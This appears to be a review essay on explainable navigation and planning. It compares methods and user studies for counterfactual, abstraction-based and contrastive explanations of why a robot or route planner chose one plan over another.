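A road map can be changed in more ways than by making ground easier or harder to cross. In *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) let the system reopen or close roads on the map, alter one-way rules, remove congestion and raise speed limits. They tested it with live traffic data on the streets within a kilometre of a King's College London building. When they drew a more direct route than the one proposed, the system's explanation was that Endell Street was closed and Long Acre was one-way.

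A driver can also ask why the route doesn't pass a particular place. This is harder to explain because many routes may pass it, and the shortest of them may not have the simplest explanation. In one case, the shortest route needed 11 changes, but searching other routes reduced the number to four. Across 100 problems that the wider search could solve, using only the shortest route produced an explanation for only 71.

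An explanation with fewer changes isn't always clearer, though. In the explanation with four changes, the driver's route was not optimal partly "because Strand is not closed to traffic". Closing the Strand would remove a competing route, but a driver given this reason may not understand why an open road is a problem.

Another answer gives the 20 mph speed limit on Gray's Inn Road as the reason. The system only tests raising a limit to 70 mph, the British maximum, so its answer doesn't show that 30 mph would be enough. Alsheeb and Brandão didn't test whether drivers understood the explanations.

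The road that would have to change can be different from the one the user asks about. In a small example in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025), a planner must keep a route's tolls within a budget of 8, and the question is how to keep traffic out of the city centre. Lowering the toll on a different road by one unit is enough.

*Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, developed mainly at Google, that looks for the traffic delays behind a change from the usual route. It starts with every road at its normal speed and puts back as few delays as possible to make today's route at least as fast as every alternative, so the driver doesn't need to name a foil. For a driver in Seattle sent along the I-90 motorway, the explanation is heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge.

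Finding the smallest set of delays is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Schild and colleagues therefore solve an easier linear program that lets the algorithm put back part of a delay. They tested the algorithm on maps of Washington State and Baden-Württemberg, each with more than 13 million connections between road segments.

In one test, the researchers closed roads along up to nine successive routes and allowed delays on every other road too. The explanations named only closed roads in at least 93.5% of usable trips in every set. A simpler method, which lists all the delays on each faster route in turn, always named other roads too. On a smaller part of the map, the new algorithm took 50 milliseconds per trip. The researchers measured how short and relevant the explanations were, but did not ask drivers what they understood.

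Schild and colleagues suggest that the same method could explain why a safe or scenic route differs from the fastest one. In the office example, the normal value of a stretch would be its minutes, and penalties for collisions and intrusiveness would replace traffic. Without penalties, route B is best, with a total of 5 against 10 for route A. Restoring the penalty on two of B's cluttered stretches raises its total to 11, making A the best route.

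The robot would therefore name two stretches, which are enough to justify route A, whereas the method of Brandão and colleagues would name three, which would change the route if cleared. Both answers are correct, but a user who cleared only the robot's two stretches would find it still taking route A.

### A competition with fixed preferences

The European PEER project (2025) ran a competition at IJCAI, a large AI conference, on explaining routes to wheelchair users. Entrants received maps of Amsterdam and a route the user expected. They had to find the fewest changes to pavement widths, kerb heights and path types that would make that route, or one very similar, the best. In the organisers' example, the user's shorter route would be the best if one segment were a little wider.

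*Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (Vos and Lutz, 2026) describes an entry that works much like the incremental method of Brandão and colleagues. It adds competing routes to an integer program until the user's route is the best one. It needed fewer than 200 competing routes on 19 of the 25 practice problems, but 10,832 on one. It still solved each problem in under 8 seconds.

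In the final evaluation it averaged 9.0 seconds, against 118.8 for the next-fastest entry, and ranked fourth for solution quality. Vos and Lutz required an exact match with the user's route, which probably lowered the quality somewhat, because the competition accepted close matches and these may need fewer changes.

The competition's planner explicitly weights distances. With typical settings, a metre of crossing counts as 1.4 metres, and a metre of the user's preferred type of path counts as 0.6. But the *rules and guidelines* tell entrants to assume that the user's settings are correct, and the permitted changes don't include removing crossings. The explanation can therefore give a reason other than the real one.

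Suppose the planner prefers footpaths and counts each metre of crossing as 1.4 metres. It chooses a 105-metre route with no crossings over a 100-metre route with 20 metres of crossings, which counts as 108 metres. Neither route includes a footpath. Changing 10 metres of ordinary pavement on the shorter route to footpath would bring it down to 104, so the system could correctly say that this route would have won if that stretch were a footpath. But the route lost because of its crossings. A user who doesn't mind crossings would be better off learning about the factor of 1.4 and asking for a lower one.

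### Showing the search itself

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, instead show people how the planner searches. Their display draws the tree of paths that an algorithm explores, with six levels of detail. They argue that people who understand the search should naturally understand the route it produces.

A study of 40 people without expertise in path planning suggested that more detailed levels helped participants understand the algorithm more correctly and confidently. Some levels confused people, especially when the algorithm did something they didn't expect. Algorithms that explore by random sampling seemed easier to follow than those that search a graph.

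A person can understand the search without understanding the costs that guide it. Someone watching the office robot plan its route could see route B's total cost rise quickly along the cluttered corridor. Unless the display separated minutes from collisions, they couldn't tell whether the corridor was slow or risky, or how much delay the robot would accept to avoid the risk.

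## Explaining what causes the difference in cost

The warehouse system showed users how much longer their alternative would take, but not why. Similarly, a user who hears that route B would add 0.4 expected collisions doesn't know what the robot might hit. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) present a program that looks for the reason by removing details from the planning problem until the original plan and the user's alternative cost the same. It then gives the removed details as the explanation.

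Suppose a planner assigns a delivery to truck 1, and a user asks why it didn't use truck 2. The system turns the question into a constraint that truck 2 must make the delivery, and finds that the job then takes longer. If the system replied only that truck 2 has to take a longer route, the user would probably ask why. If the system deletes the weight limit on a bridge from its model, truck 2 can follow the same route as truck 1, and the two plans take equally long. The weight limit is therefore a cause of the difference. Krarup and colleagues were inspired by Lipton's proposal that an explanation should cite a difference between what happened and the foil, the alternative that didn't happen.

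### What the program can remove

A simplified problem is an abstraction of the original if every plan that solves the original also solves the simplified one. Deleting the weight limit produces an abstraction, because any truck that could cross the bridge before still can. Since all the old plans remain available, an abstraction can lower the cost of the best plan but never raise it.

In the main example, a driver has to deliver meat to one place and cereal to another, using either an ordinary truck or a refrigerated one. The meat's destination is 20 minutes from the depot, the cereal's is 10 minutes from it, and the two are 15 minutes apart. Meat spoils after 22 minutes without refrigeration. The best plan is to take the refrigerated truck and deliver the cereal first, which takes 25 minutes. A user who asks for the ordinary truck gets a 35-minute plan that delivers the meat first, because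 delivering the cereal first would get the meat there three minutes too late.

The program can make four kinds of change:

| What the program removes | Example |
|---|---|
| A fact, wherever the model uses it | Whether a truck is refrigerated |
| A condition for an action | Food must be fresh on delivery |
| The duration of an action | Driving can take any amount of time |
| The time of an event | The planner chooses when the meat spoils |

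It starts with single changes and then tries combinations. After each change, it solves both the original problem and the user's version again.

### Convergence and perturbation

Deleting enough of a problem will make almost any two plans cost the same, so the program needs a way to choose between explanations. The 2024 version prefers the fewest changes, then the smallest effect on the cost of the original plan. Two papers from 2026 replace this with a pair of measures. Let $M(\pi)$ be the cost of the original plan and $M(\pi^c)$ the cost of the user's alternative, and let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi^c_\alpha$ be the corresponding plans after abstraction $\alpha$. The degrees of convergence and perturbation are

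$$\mathrm{Conv}=1-\frac{|M(\pi_\alpha)-M(\pi^c_\alpha)|}{|M(\pi)-M(\pi^c)|},\qquad \mathrm{Pert}=\frac{|M(\pi)-M(\pi_\alpha)|}{M(\pi)}.$$

Convergence is the share of the cost difference that disappears. Perturbation is the proportion by which the cost of the original problem's best plan falls. Ideally, convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0.

Suppose the driver in the food example also does five minutes of paperwork at the end. The original plan now takes 30 minutes and the user's alternative takes 40.

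| Removed | Original | User's alternative | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiling deadline | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving times | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Paperwork | 25 | 35 | 0 | 0.17 |

The spoiling deadline is the best of the three explanations for the difference between the two plans. Removing the driving times eliminates the difference but also removes most of the job, and removing the paperwork shortens both plans equally, so it doesn't explain why they differ.

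However, a perfect score doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. In the 2024 experiment on the food problem, Krarup and colleagues tried 585 combinations of changes, of which 489 brought the two costs within two minutes of each other. Eight were equally good by the program's criteria. One of these changed the spoiling deadline, but the one the program found first removed the fact that records which truck a package is in. Without that fact, the refrigerated truck can keep the meat fresh from the depot while the ordinary truck delivers it. This closes the gap without changing the original cost, but few users would accept it as the reason for the difference.

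The program found its first explanation for the food problem in 20 seconds, but took almost three hours for a rover problem that needed two changes at once. It also printed its explanations in planning code, and Krarup and colleagues left translating them into ordinary sentences for future work. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, present a system of several large language models that could help with this translation, because it can work with any method of generating explanations. They tested it on explanations of conflicts between goals.

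### How people explain a worse plan

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people online to find out what reasons people give for such differences. The participants read descriptions of four problems: delivering food, taking images with a satellite, building houses and collecting samples with a rover. They saw the best plan for each problem and explained why adding a particular constraint made the plan slower or impossible. Each problem had two such questions, so the study produced 160 explanations.

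The researchers classified 123 explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive. For example, one satellite question was why a job took longer when a particular instrument had to take one of the images. A causal answer was that this instrument could take only one of the two types of image, so the satellite needed both instruments. A descriptive answer was that using two instruments involved more steps. Two coders agreed on about 89% of the classifications (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63).

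People may volunteer causes less often than this in ordinary conversation, because every question here began with "Explain why". In three of the eight questions, the constraint also made the problem impossible, so there was no second plan to describe. Even so, nearly a quarter of the explanations gave no cause.

The researchers then checked whether each explanation mentioned a detail that their program could remove from the planning problem. Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94%) did, and the researchers concluded that people use abstraction to explain differences between plans. The evidence for this is weaker than the 94% suggests, because an explanation counted if it mentioned a suitable condition or duration, even if the explanation was descriptive or the detail didn't affect the costs. Someone who says that a truck is too heavy for a bridge may not have imagined the problem without the weight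 limit.

The effect of removing each detail is more informative. The researchers extracted 265 abstractions and reported these totals:

| Effect of the removal | Number |
|---|---|
| Closes the whole gap and leaves the original cost unchanged | 127 |
| Closes the whole gap but lowers the original cost | 32 |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 |
| Closes none of it | 48 |

On these figures, 60% of the abstractions closed the whole gap, and 79.9% of those left the original cost unchanged. But the second percentage is uncertain. The paper's detailed list of abstractions has 144 in the first row and 15 in the second, which would make it 91%. The list also puts 37 mentions of durations, such as driving time, in the first row, although removing a duration would normally shorten the original plan too. Moving all 37 to the second row would reduce the figure to 67%, still a majority.

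The 60% may be too low, because the measure doesn't always fit the question. One question asked why the food delivery became impossible with a large unrefrigerated truck. Sixteen of the 20 participants answered that the truck was too heavy for the bridge. This answers the question, since the delivery would be possible without the weight limit. But the delivery would still take longer than in the original plan, so the researchers counted the answer as closing only part of the gap. Counting it as complete would raise the figure to 66%.

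Some explanations were wrong. In the satellite problem, people often blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. A program that imitated people's explanations too closely would repeat such mistakes.

The researchers also predicted that people would cite a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations contained one abstraction. Another 43 contained two, and 37 contained three or more. People may cite several because they describe how a cause leads to its effect. In the food problem, they mentioned that the truck had no refrigeration, that the meat would spoil and that the drive would take longer. Removing any one of these eliminates the difference, according to the researchers' classification, but someone told only about the spoiling meat might not see why it made the truck slower.

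The significance tests treat all these answers as independent, although they came from 20 people and eight questions. This probably doesn't matter for the finding that most explanations were causal, because the majority was large. But if abstractions from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 60% would probably no longer differ significantly from half at the 1% level the researchers used. They describe the study as exploratory and leave proper tests of their hypotheses to future work.

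### Using the findings to guide the search

In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) use the study to improve the 2024 program. The new version doesn't retry a combination of changes in a different order or add to one that already closes the gap. It also rejects changes that would introduce new actions into the original plan, to preserve as much of the original problem as possible.

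Another rule relies on the fact that abstractions can't make plans more expensive, so once a change has made the original plan cheaper, further changes can't bring its perturbation back to zero. The researchers therefore propose adding changes only while the user's alternative still costs more than the original plan did at the start. They say perturbation must be zero in those cases, but it isn't always. In the food example, removing the paperwork shortens the original plan from 30 minutes to 25, while the user's alternative still takes 35. The paper's pseudocode instead continues from changes that have already closed this cost gap, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

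The researchers also compared three ways of choosing which change to try next by running the program on 42 constrained problems from planning competitions. The times are averages over problems where the program found such explanations, and the last column is an average over all problems.

| What the program tries first | Time to close the gap | Time to close it without changing the original cost | Explanations found of each kind |
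|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 323 s | 429 s | 6 and 6 |
| Smallest remaining gap | 232 s | 339 s | 8 and 8 |
| Smallest change in the original cost | 252 s | 356 s | 8 and 7 |
| Fewest differences from the original plan's actions | 218 s | 327 s | 6 and 6 |

The search found the first explanation about a third faster when it preferred plans with similar actions than when it had no preference. But all four versions included the new rules for skipping combinations, so the experiment doesn't show how much time those rules saved. Even the fastest version took over three and a half minutes on average, mostly because it had to solve so many planning problems. That delay may be acceptable for a team planning a rover's next day, but not for someone who has stopped a robot in a corridor.

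The link to the user study is also weaker than the title suggests. The companion paper says that people tend to use fewer abstractions, although the study didn't support the prediction of a single cause. It also assumes that people prefer explanations with less perturbation, but the study recorded only what people wrote, not which explanations they preferred to receive. The constraints in the timing experiment were random, not based on users' questions. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that people may not find human-like explanations satisfactory, and plan to test this.

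### What a list of gains and losses leaves out

"Route B would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions" is a descriptive explanation by the standards of the 2026 study, because it gives the differences between the routes but not the reason B is riskier. If the robot added that B passes six cluttered stretches of corridor, the user would have a cause they could check. Sukkerd and colleagues' pictures already provide some of this information.

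But the user may want to know why the robot chose A rather than why B is riskier. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) draws a similar distinction for a car that stops for pedestrians. Their presence is the material cause, while the reason is that the car would otherwise have hit them. A tradeoff explanation gives this kind of reason, that the robot took A to avoid the extra collisions on B. Describing the clutter can't replace this reason, because the boxes would make B just as risky even if the robot gave collisions no weight.

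Experts seem to want both kinds of information. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *How experts explain motion planner output*, surveyed 29 people experienced with programs that plan a robot's movements. When the only explanation was that one path had a lower cost than another, participants asked for the tradeoffs behind it, such as whether turning the robot's base had a lower cost than moving it. When the explanation was that several constraints conflicted, three participants wanted to know why. These specialists were thinking mainly about debugging, so other users may want different information.

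Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, make the same criticism of explanations that say only which goals conflict. Their program looks for the smallest relaxation that would remove the conflict. In their example, a rover can't upload data from both of two samples because uploads can start only between times 4 and 6. Its explanation is that the rover could upload both if this window opened three units earlier or closed one unit later. This is more precise than deleting the window, because it tells the user how large a change would be enough.

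That difference matters when a plan involves several objectives. Krarup and colleagues measured every plan in their study by its completion time, so no participant had to explain a conflict between objectives. The companion paper mentions a petrol truck that is rejected in favour of an electric one because the petrol truck produces more emissions. If the two trucks had equal emissions, the two plans would cost the same. But if the petrol truck were also faster, its plan would become the better choice, and the best plan would cost less than before.

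The same thing happens in the office. Clearing all six stretches on route B would reduce its total from 24.5 to 6.5, below route A's 17.5. The robot would then choose B even without the user's constraint, so convergence would be 1 but perturbation would be 0.63. Clearing only two stretches would leave B at 18.5, giving a convergence of 0.86 and a perturbation of 0. Whenever a foil is better on one objective, removing its entire loss on the other makes it better than the chosen plan. A program that searches for zero perturbation will therefore tend to reject the most natural explanation of the loss.

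A partial relaxation could avoid this problem. If route B's expected collisions fell from 0.6 to about 0.37, its total would equal A's, so convergence would be 1 and perturbation 0. The robot could then tell the user that the two routes would be equally good, with B five minutes faster but having about 0.17 more expected collisions. Dividing 5 by 0.17 would show the user that the robot accepts about 30 minutes of delay to avoid a collision, which is its actual exchange rate rather than a limit on it. Eifler and colleagues relaxed only resources and time windows, but the same idea would work for any objective that the robot can state as an amount.

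## Choosing which differences to mention

Two routes through an office can differ at every turn, as well as in travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and a listener is unlikely to listen to the full list. Designers therefore need a rule for choosing which differences the robot mentions. The rule also affects what people can infer about how much weight the robot gives each objective, because a partial comparison can be misleading.

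### Critical moves, responsibility and constrictiveness

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, took three criteria from the social sciences and turned them into formulas. In their example, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid by the shortest route. Each move succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If $\rho(s')$ is the expected distance from square $s'$ to the destination, the impact of taking action $a$ in square $s$ is

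$$\omega(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s').$$

Selectiveness determines which moves the robot explains. A square is critical if the highest and lowest impacts of the actions available there differ by more than a threshold $\alpha$, which the designer sets. Square 10, for example, is 6.666 moves from the destination. From there, the robot can go east, to a square 5.555 moves from the destination, or south, to one 9.999 moves from it. The impact of going east is 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666, or about 5.67, and the impact of going south is about 9.67. The difference is 4, so the square is critical for any threshold below 4.

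The responsibility of an action is its impact minus the lowest impact available in that square:

$$\zeta(s,a)=\omega(s,a)-\min_{a'}\omega(s,a').$$

The robot's objective is a short route, so responsibility here is the extra distance an action adds compared with the best action. Going south has a responsibility of 4, and going east has 0.

Constrictiveness concerns how many choices a move leaves open. The system builds a tree of everything that could follow the move and counts the actions available in the tree's critical squares. A higher count means a less constrictive move. The count is four after going east and two after going south.

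The criteria lead to different explanations of the same route:

| Explanation | What the robot tells the user |
|---|---|
| One move, no reason | It goes east at square 10 |
| Responsibility | It goes east there because this leads to the shortest route |
| Constrictiveness | It goes east there because this leaves the most flexible route |
| Whole path, no reasons | All seven moves |
| Selectiveness | The four critical moves, and that all other choices give equivalent routes |
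| All three criteria | The four critical moves, each with one or both reasons |

The flexibility explanation could mislead someone who wants to know the robot's priorities. Going east does leave more choices open, but the planner in this example minimises distance and gives flexibility no weight, so it would go east even if that left fewer open.

The responsibility explanation does give the planner's objective, but it can't include a disadvantage. Suppose a designer used it in the office and calculated responsibility separately for each objective. At the junction where turning left leads to route A and going straight on leads to B, the robot could say that it turned left because this leads to fewer collisions, but it wouldn't tell the user that route A takes five minutes longer.

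### What 100 participants thought of the explanations

Chen, Boggess and Feng showed 100 people on Mechanical Turk three routes on ten-by-ten grids. Each route came with the six kinds of explanation in the table and a version with no explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it to be correct.

Giving responsibility as a reason raised both ratings compared with stating the move alone. Giving flexibility as a reason raised understanding but hardly affected trust. Selectiveness lowered both ratings compared with a list of every move, although people spent less time on the survey questions about the shorter explanation. Participants also chose the explanations they preferred from several groups:

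| Options | Share choosing each |
|---|---|
| Responsibility or one move with no reason | 46% and 38% |
| Constrictiveness or one move with no reason | 48% and 32% |
| Critical moves only or every move | 26.3% and 57.7% |
| Responsibility, constrictiveness, selectiveness or all three | 20.7%, 27%, 23.7% and 28.7% |

People liked getting a reason but disliked having part of the route left out. Chen and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations increase understanding, but the version with all three criteria did not increase it as they had predicted. They suspect this was partly because moves were left out.

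The study measured whether people felt they understood, but didn't ask them to predict a move or judge a route. Its significance tests also treat 2,100 ratings from 100 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The finding about selectiveness is still plausible, because someone who sees only four of a route's moves has to trust that the robot left out only moves that don't matter.

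### Letting users choose

The same three researchers then let users decide what the robot explains. Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, describe a system with four settings. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 88, who made these choices:

| Setting | What it controls | Participants' choices |
|---|---|---|
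| Objective | What the robot plans for | Shortest path 45, safest path 27, both 16 |
| Locality | Which part of the route it explains | Whole route 67, highways only 15, a single position 4, alleyways only 2 |
| Specificity | How much detail it gives | All information 69, important information 19 |
| Corpus | Its wording | Lefts and rights 77, landmarks 11 |

At least three quarters of participants agreed on each of the last three settings, so a sensible default for each would suit most people. They were much more divided about the objective, so a designer who had to pick one for the robot to mention would have trouble finding one that suited everybody.

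The objective also differs from the other settings because it changes the robot's plan. If a user changes only the locality, specificity or corpus, the system checks that they want another explanation of the same route. If they change the objective, it asks them to confirm and then plans again. In the office, a user who chose the shortest path would get route B, and one who chose the safest would get D. To choose A, the robot would need a figure for how many extra minutes are acceptable to avoid a collision. None of the four settings supplies this, even for the people who wanted a path that was both short and safe.

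Users can also ask why the robot makes one move rather than another. The robot replies that its move is part of the optimal plan for the objective and that the other move can't guarantee that objective. This tells users almost nothing about the robot's priorities, since the users set the objective themselves.

Participants saw nine examples across three maps, each with a personalised and a basic explanation, and could change their settings between examples. Of these participants, 53 made a total of 178 changes, about 3.4 each, and 35 made none. Boggess and colleagues take this as evidence that people need to be able to update their preferences, but some participants may only have been curious about what the other options did.

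Participants found personalised explanations more satisfying (p = 0.012) but no easier to understand (p = 0.50). They chose the personalised explanation only 57% of the time when comparing the two explanations for each example, but 92% preferred personalised explanations overall when asked at the end. They may have liked having control more than they liked the resulting sentences. The comparison also favoured personalisation, because the sample personalised explanation includes a reason ("because it leads to the shortest route"), while the basic one only describes the robot moving towards the destination.

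### Removing what two plans share

A system can also shorten a comparison without asking about preferences, by leaving out whatever is the same in both plans. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, do this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that a program can reason about. In their example, someone asks a robot for a drink, and it has to choose between two plans:

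| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 6 | 27 | 27 seconds |
| Bring cola | 8 | 59 | 59 seconds |

The robot stores its knowledge as statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "bringing tea – has cost – tea cost". A separate statement gives the tea cost its value, 27. This lets the robot record that one cost is better than another, which the ontology language doesn't allow for two bare numbers. Simple rules then compare the plans on each quality, counting lower values as better, and add statements such as "bringing tea is a cheaper plan than bringing cola".

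Under another rule, one plan is better than another if it is better on every quality. Tea is better on all three, so the robot can conclude that bringing tea is the better plan. But the rule can never rank one Pareto-optimal plan above another. If the designer added collisions and intrusiveness as qualities, the robot could work out that route A is faster than D and that D has fewer collisions, but not which is better overall. The rule is even stricter than Pareto-optimality, since it would not rank A above a route with 13 minutes, 0.3 collisions and 3 points, because the two are equally intrusive. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues offer the rule as an example and note that users could give the qualities different weights instead.

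The ACXON algorithm builds an explanation by collecting statements at one of three levels of detail. The first level covers direct relations between the plans, such as which is cheaper. The second adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and the third adds details about those, including numerical values. ACXON then deletes pairs of statements that link both plans to the same thing in the same way, along with any further details about that thing. It combines the remaining statements into sentences.

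The researchers compared ACXON with an earlier algorithm that describes each plan separately. They used 30 pairs of plans from three planning-competition domains and estimated how long the text would take to hear at 160 words per minute:

| Level of detail | Earlier algorithm | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 171 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 3 | 783 seconds | 259 seconds |

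At the third level, ACXON cut the average number of statements from 306 to 91, but few people would listen to a robot for over four minutes. At the first level, ACXON's text is longer than the earlier algorithm's because the latter contains only the statement that both things are plans. The researchers suggest starting with the first level and adding detail on request. That initial explanation would leave out the amounts a listener needs to infer anything about exchange rates.

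No people took part in this evaluation. Most of ACXON's text scored at about college level on a readability formula, and the text includes clumsy phrases like "is better plan than and is cheaper plan than". The two plans in each of the 30 pairs also came from different planning problems, so they had different tasks. Two routes for the same delivery might have more in common, which would let ACXON remove more.

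### How much to say, and when

Recent studies suggest that people accept short explanations if they contain the right reason. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that behaves unexpectedly. For example, when a user asks it to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher, the robot goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its hands full. Explanations that gave only the action averaged 1.5 out of 5 for usefulness, and those that gave only the overall goal averaged 1.6. Those that gave the circumstances behind the decision averaged 4.4. Adding an unnecessary action lowered this to 4.1, and listing the robot's beliefs at length lowered it to 3.9.

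This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that people disliked shorter explanations. Their selective version left out some of the route's moves and gave no reason for the ones it included, while the best explanations in the kitchen study gave only the reason.

Each extra point of surprise at the kitchen robot, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that people wanted an explanation by 3.3. A robot can't observe surprise directly, so Wang and colleagues have it keep a list of the actions a user would expect after each action. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it to the list to avoid explaining it again. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) also uses a record of what the user knows, but to reduce detail, and its evaluation used synthetic data.

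The best new evidence on navigation comes from *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which tested a robot guide dog. Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway while it spoke in phrases of at most eight words. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

| What the robot described | Interval | Mean satisfaction (1 to 5) |
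|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and the route ahead | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and the route ahead | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Only the difference between the last two rows remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Those conditions also differed in how many camera images the robot used for each phrase, so the interval may not be the only cause. The sighted participants found the more frequent comments overwhelming, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. Because most of the data came from sighted people, the study can't establish the best interval for the robot's intended users.

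Preferences vary among blind users too. In *WanderGuide* (2025), a study of a robot that guides blind people around buildings, participants who mainly wanted to reach a destination preferred short descriptions, while others enjoyed imagining the scene. In *Explainable Robot Navigation* (2025), Halilovic reports that people usually preferred pictures and text together, and lists level of detail and timing among the topics he still planned to study.

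*Parametric User Abstractions for Controllable and Adaptive Explanation in Human–Robot Interaction* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, 2026) proposes that a robot learn such preferences from feedback. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to explain without being asked, the robot could start with one imaginary vote on each side. After three positive reactions and one negative, it would estimate the user's preference for unprompted explanations at 4/6, or about 67%. The researchers have not tested it on people.

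### When the robot leaves out the wrong thing

Suppose a user asks why the robot didn't take route D, and it replies that its own route, A, is six minutes faster. This is true and is why the robot chose A. But D has half as many expected collisions, which is probably why the user asked about it. If the user counts a collision as 100 minutes and otherwise agrees with the robot, A's total is 31.5 and D's is 27.5. The user would be better off with D, but the robot's answer gives them no reason to think so.

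If a robot ranks differences by its own weights and mentions only the largest, it will always mention its own plan's advantage and leave out the disadvantage when two plans differ on only two objectives. For example, the robot chose A over D because the six minutes count for more in its total than the 0.1 collisions, which count for 3, so it would mention only the six minutes. This is most likely to mislead users whose weights differ from the robot's, and they have the most to gain from an explanation.

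A robot that explains only critical states can leave out the whole choice between two routes. Suppose routes A and D separate at a junction, and the robot explains only choices that change its weighted total by more than 5. The totals differ by 3, because the time saved partly cancels the extra collisions, so the robot doesn't mention the junction. Using Chen and colleagues' wording, it would even tell the user that the routes are equivalent. This rule leaves out near-ties, from which a listener would learn the most about the weights.

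Leaving out a disadvantage of the rejected route can make a listener overestimate how much the robot cares about the others. Suppose another route takes 5 minutes, has 0.3 expected collisions and passes through eight semi-private rooms. Its total is 18, so the robot still prefers A. If the robot says only that saving five minutes isn't worth 0.1 more collisions, a listener will conclude that it counts a collision as at least 50 minutes. It actually counts a collision as 30 minutes, and it prefers A only because the other route also passes through five more rooms, which the explanation omitted.

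ACXON avoids this error if the robot uses the full comparison, because it removes only what the plans share. A listener who knows this can infer that the plans are equal on any objective the robot doesn't mention. The template of Sukkerd and colleagues also gives both gains and losses. For route D, both fit within an eight-word limit: "Six minutes faster, but twice the collision risk." The user couldn't calculate an exchange rate from this, but they would know what the robot had given up.

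Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues warn that an explanation can become too short to include relevant knowledge, and suggest that longer ones may be safer when the robot doesn't know the user's preferences. The choices of the 69 people who asked Boggess and colleagues' system for all the information also support longer explanations. But these studies measured what people liked, how long they took or how long a text was. None tested whether leaving out an objective leads people to accept a route they would otherwise reject. Researchers could test this by telling all participants that a collision counts as 100 minutes, but telling only half of them that route D is safer.
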